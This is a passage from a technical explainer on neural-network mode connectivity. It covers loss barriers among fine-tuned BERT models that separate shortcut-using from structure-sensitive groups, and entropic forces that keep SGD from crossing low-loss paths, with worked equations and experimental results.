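| Both terms | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

With the barrier term alone, accuracy with a randomly placed box was 68.8%, so either term alone produced most of the gain here. On CIFAR-100 the barrier term was essential. With random cues, accuracy was 36.5% with the barrier term alone and 17.5% with the representation term alone. On the clothing dataset, accuracy was only 41.8% with the barrier term alone, compared with 67.5% with both terms. A network can create a barrier by learning to avoid the class that the cue indicates, so a barrier doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the intended feature.

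### Fine-tuned language models

A barrier can also appear between networks fine-tuned from the same weights on the same data. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT, an early language model. The copies differed in the order of the training examples and, on most tasks, in the random starting weights of the final layer.

In the MNLI task, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. It can often succeed by checking whether the sentences share words. To detect this shortcut, Juneja and colleagues used pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it.

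The reported barrier is the largest on any section of the straight line between two models, measured relative to the loss interpolated between the ends of that section. This measure also detects a rise in loss inside a dip, which a comparison with only the two models' own losses could miss. The loss was tested at eleven points on each line, using 512 validation examples.

The 100 models fine-tuned on MNLI fell into two groups, the smaller with 12 models. Barriers were low within each group and higher between them. Average accuracy on ordinary validation data was almost the same, 84.4% for the larger group and 83.9% for the smaller. On the misleading pairs, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller 9.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so even the larger group usually gave the answer the shortcut predicts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group had learned something about sentence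 structure, while the smaller one treated sentences as unordered sets of words.

Neuron matching didn't remove the separation. Researchers applied *Git Re-Basin*'s methods within each attention head, and the best neuron order they found was the original one, though they note that they may have missed a better one. Barriers in the training loss also predicted performance on the misleading pairs.

A curved path with nearly constant loss on ordinary MNLI data joined a model from one group to a model from the other, but the loss on the misleading pairs rose to a peak along the way. On straight lines between models in the word-matching group, the loss on the misleading pairs was instead lower away from the ends. In both cases, the loss on ordinary data was a poor guide to how the networks along the path handled unusual sentences.

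The groups are less clear-cut on other tasks. Models trained to judge whether two questions mean the same thing also formed two groups. Their average scores differed by 7 standard deviations on ordinary data but only 2.4 on questions with rearranged words, so the groups may reflect general quality more than a particular shortcut. On a grammar task, only one of 48 models was separate from the rest, and it did better than the others on new kinds of sentences.

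The groups also depend on how the models are trained. RoBERTa, which shares BERT's architecture and was pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups. With BERT, training the final layer first and then the whole network greatly reduced the barriers and removed the strong grouping. These results link barriers to behaviour in some fine-tuned models, but they don't provide a general test of whether two networks work alike. BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, so the results don't show whether today's language models form such groups.

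### Why training may not follow the path

Training may never follow a low-loss path, even when one exists. Low-loss curves join networks that rely on the box to networks that do not, yet fine-tuning at a small learning rate left the networks dependent on the box. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) argue that SGD noise can keep a network from reaching the other end of a path, even if the loss is constant along it, when the valley around the path is narrower in the middle. The gradient has no component along such a path, so one might otherwise expect the noise to carry the network back and forth until it reached the other end.

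Their simplest example is a valley with two coordinates and height

$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2.$$

The floor is the line $x=0$, where the height is zero for every $y$. The positive function $g(y)$ sets the curvature of the walls, so the valley is narrow where $g$ is large. A network exactly on the floor feels no force. Noise keeps knocking it onto the walls, where the downhill direction has a component along the valley:

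$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial y}=-\tfrac12\,g'(y)\,x^2.$$

This component points towards the wider part of the valley from either wall, because $x^2$ is never negative. The pushes therefore add up instead of cancelling. If $x$ changes much faster than $y$, the average of $x^2$ is $T/g(y)$, where $T$ is the strength of the noise. The average force along the floor is then

$$-\frac T2\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}.$$

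The formula of Di Carlo and colleagues omits the factor of ½, so its force is twice as large but points in the same direction. They call the force entropic because it comes from the amount of room around the floor, not from a difference in height. The force vanishes without noise.

After a long time, the probability of finding the network at a given point on the floor is proportional to $1/\sqrt{g(y)}$, and so to the width of the valley there. If $g$ is 1 at the ends and 16 in the middle, the valley is a quarter as wide in the middle, and the network spends a quarter as much time on a short stretch there as on an equal stretch at the ends.

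That is a weak barrier, but a real network has many steep directions, and their effects multiply. If the valley narrows by 10% in each of 100 directions, the probability of being in the middle falls to $0.9^{100}$ of its value at the ends, or about 1 in 38,000. A path can therefore have constant loss along its length and still be very hard to cross.

To look for this narrowing, Di Carlo and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and used AutoNEB to find paths between them. The loss had no barrier along the paths and was often lower there than at the ends. Both the curvature in the steepest direction and the curvature summed over all directions rose sharply inside the paths. In a more detailed estimate from 1,024 training images, curvature increased in every direction the estimate covered.

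Next, they placed networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back onto the path every 15 steps. Moving them back after every step would have removed the sideways movement that creates the force. The networks drifted towards the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly in that direction. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected if $T$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Momentum and Adam also strengthened the effect.

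These experiments are good evidence for a force along the paths tested, but weaker evidence that training can't get from one solution to the other. Without the correction every 15 steps, SGD left the path, so a network in ordinary training might find another route. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that AutoNEB selects only some of the many possible paths, and a wider one may exist. They describe a crossing as extremely unlikely, but the drift back to the ends doesn't show how often crossings would occur.

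Part of the extra curvature could come from smaller weights, since averaging the weights of two unrelated networks shrinks them. In layers followed by batch normalisation, rescaling the weights leaves the output unchanged, but halving their squared length doubles the curvature. A curved path that passes through similarly small weights would also have higher curvature there. The force would still exist because, as Di Carlo and colleagues point out, SGD responds to the actual curvature even when another set of weights computes the same function with less curvature.

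They also found that the valley narrows between sibling networks, which share the early part of training. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier on the straight line between siblings shrank quickly as the split was moved later in training, but a bump in the curvature persisted for later splits. ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. Two solutions can therefore be linearly connected even when the valley is narrower between them than at either end.

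The ratio of the highest to the lowest value along the line was eventually larger for curvature than for loss. From this, Di Carlo and colleagues infer that entropic forces matter relatively more late in training. But these ratios don't compare the forces directly. The force from a slope in the valley floor doesn't depend on the noise, whereas the force from narrowing is proportional to $T$, so which is stronger depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as the shape of the valley.
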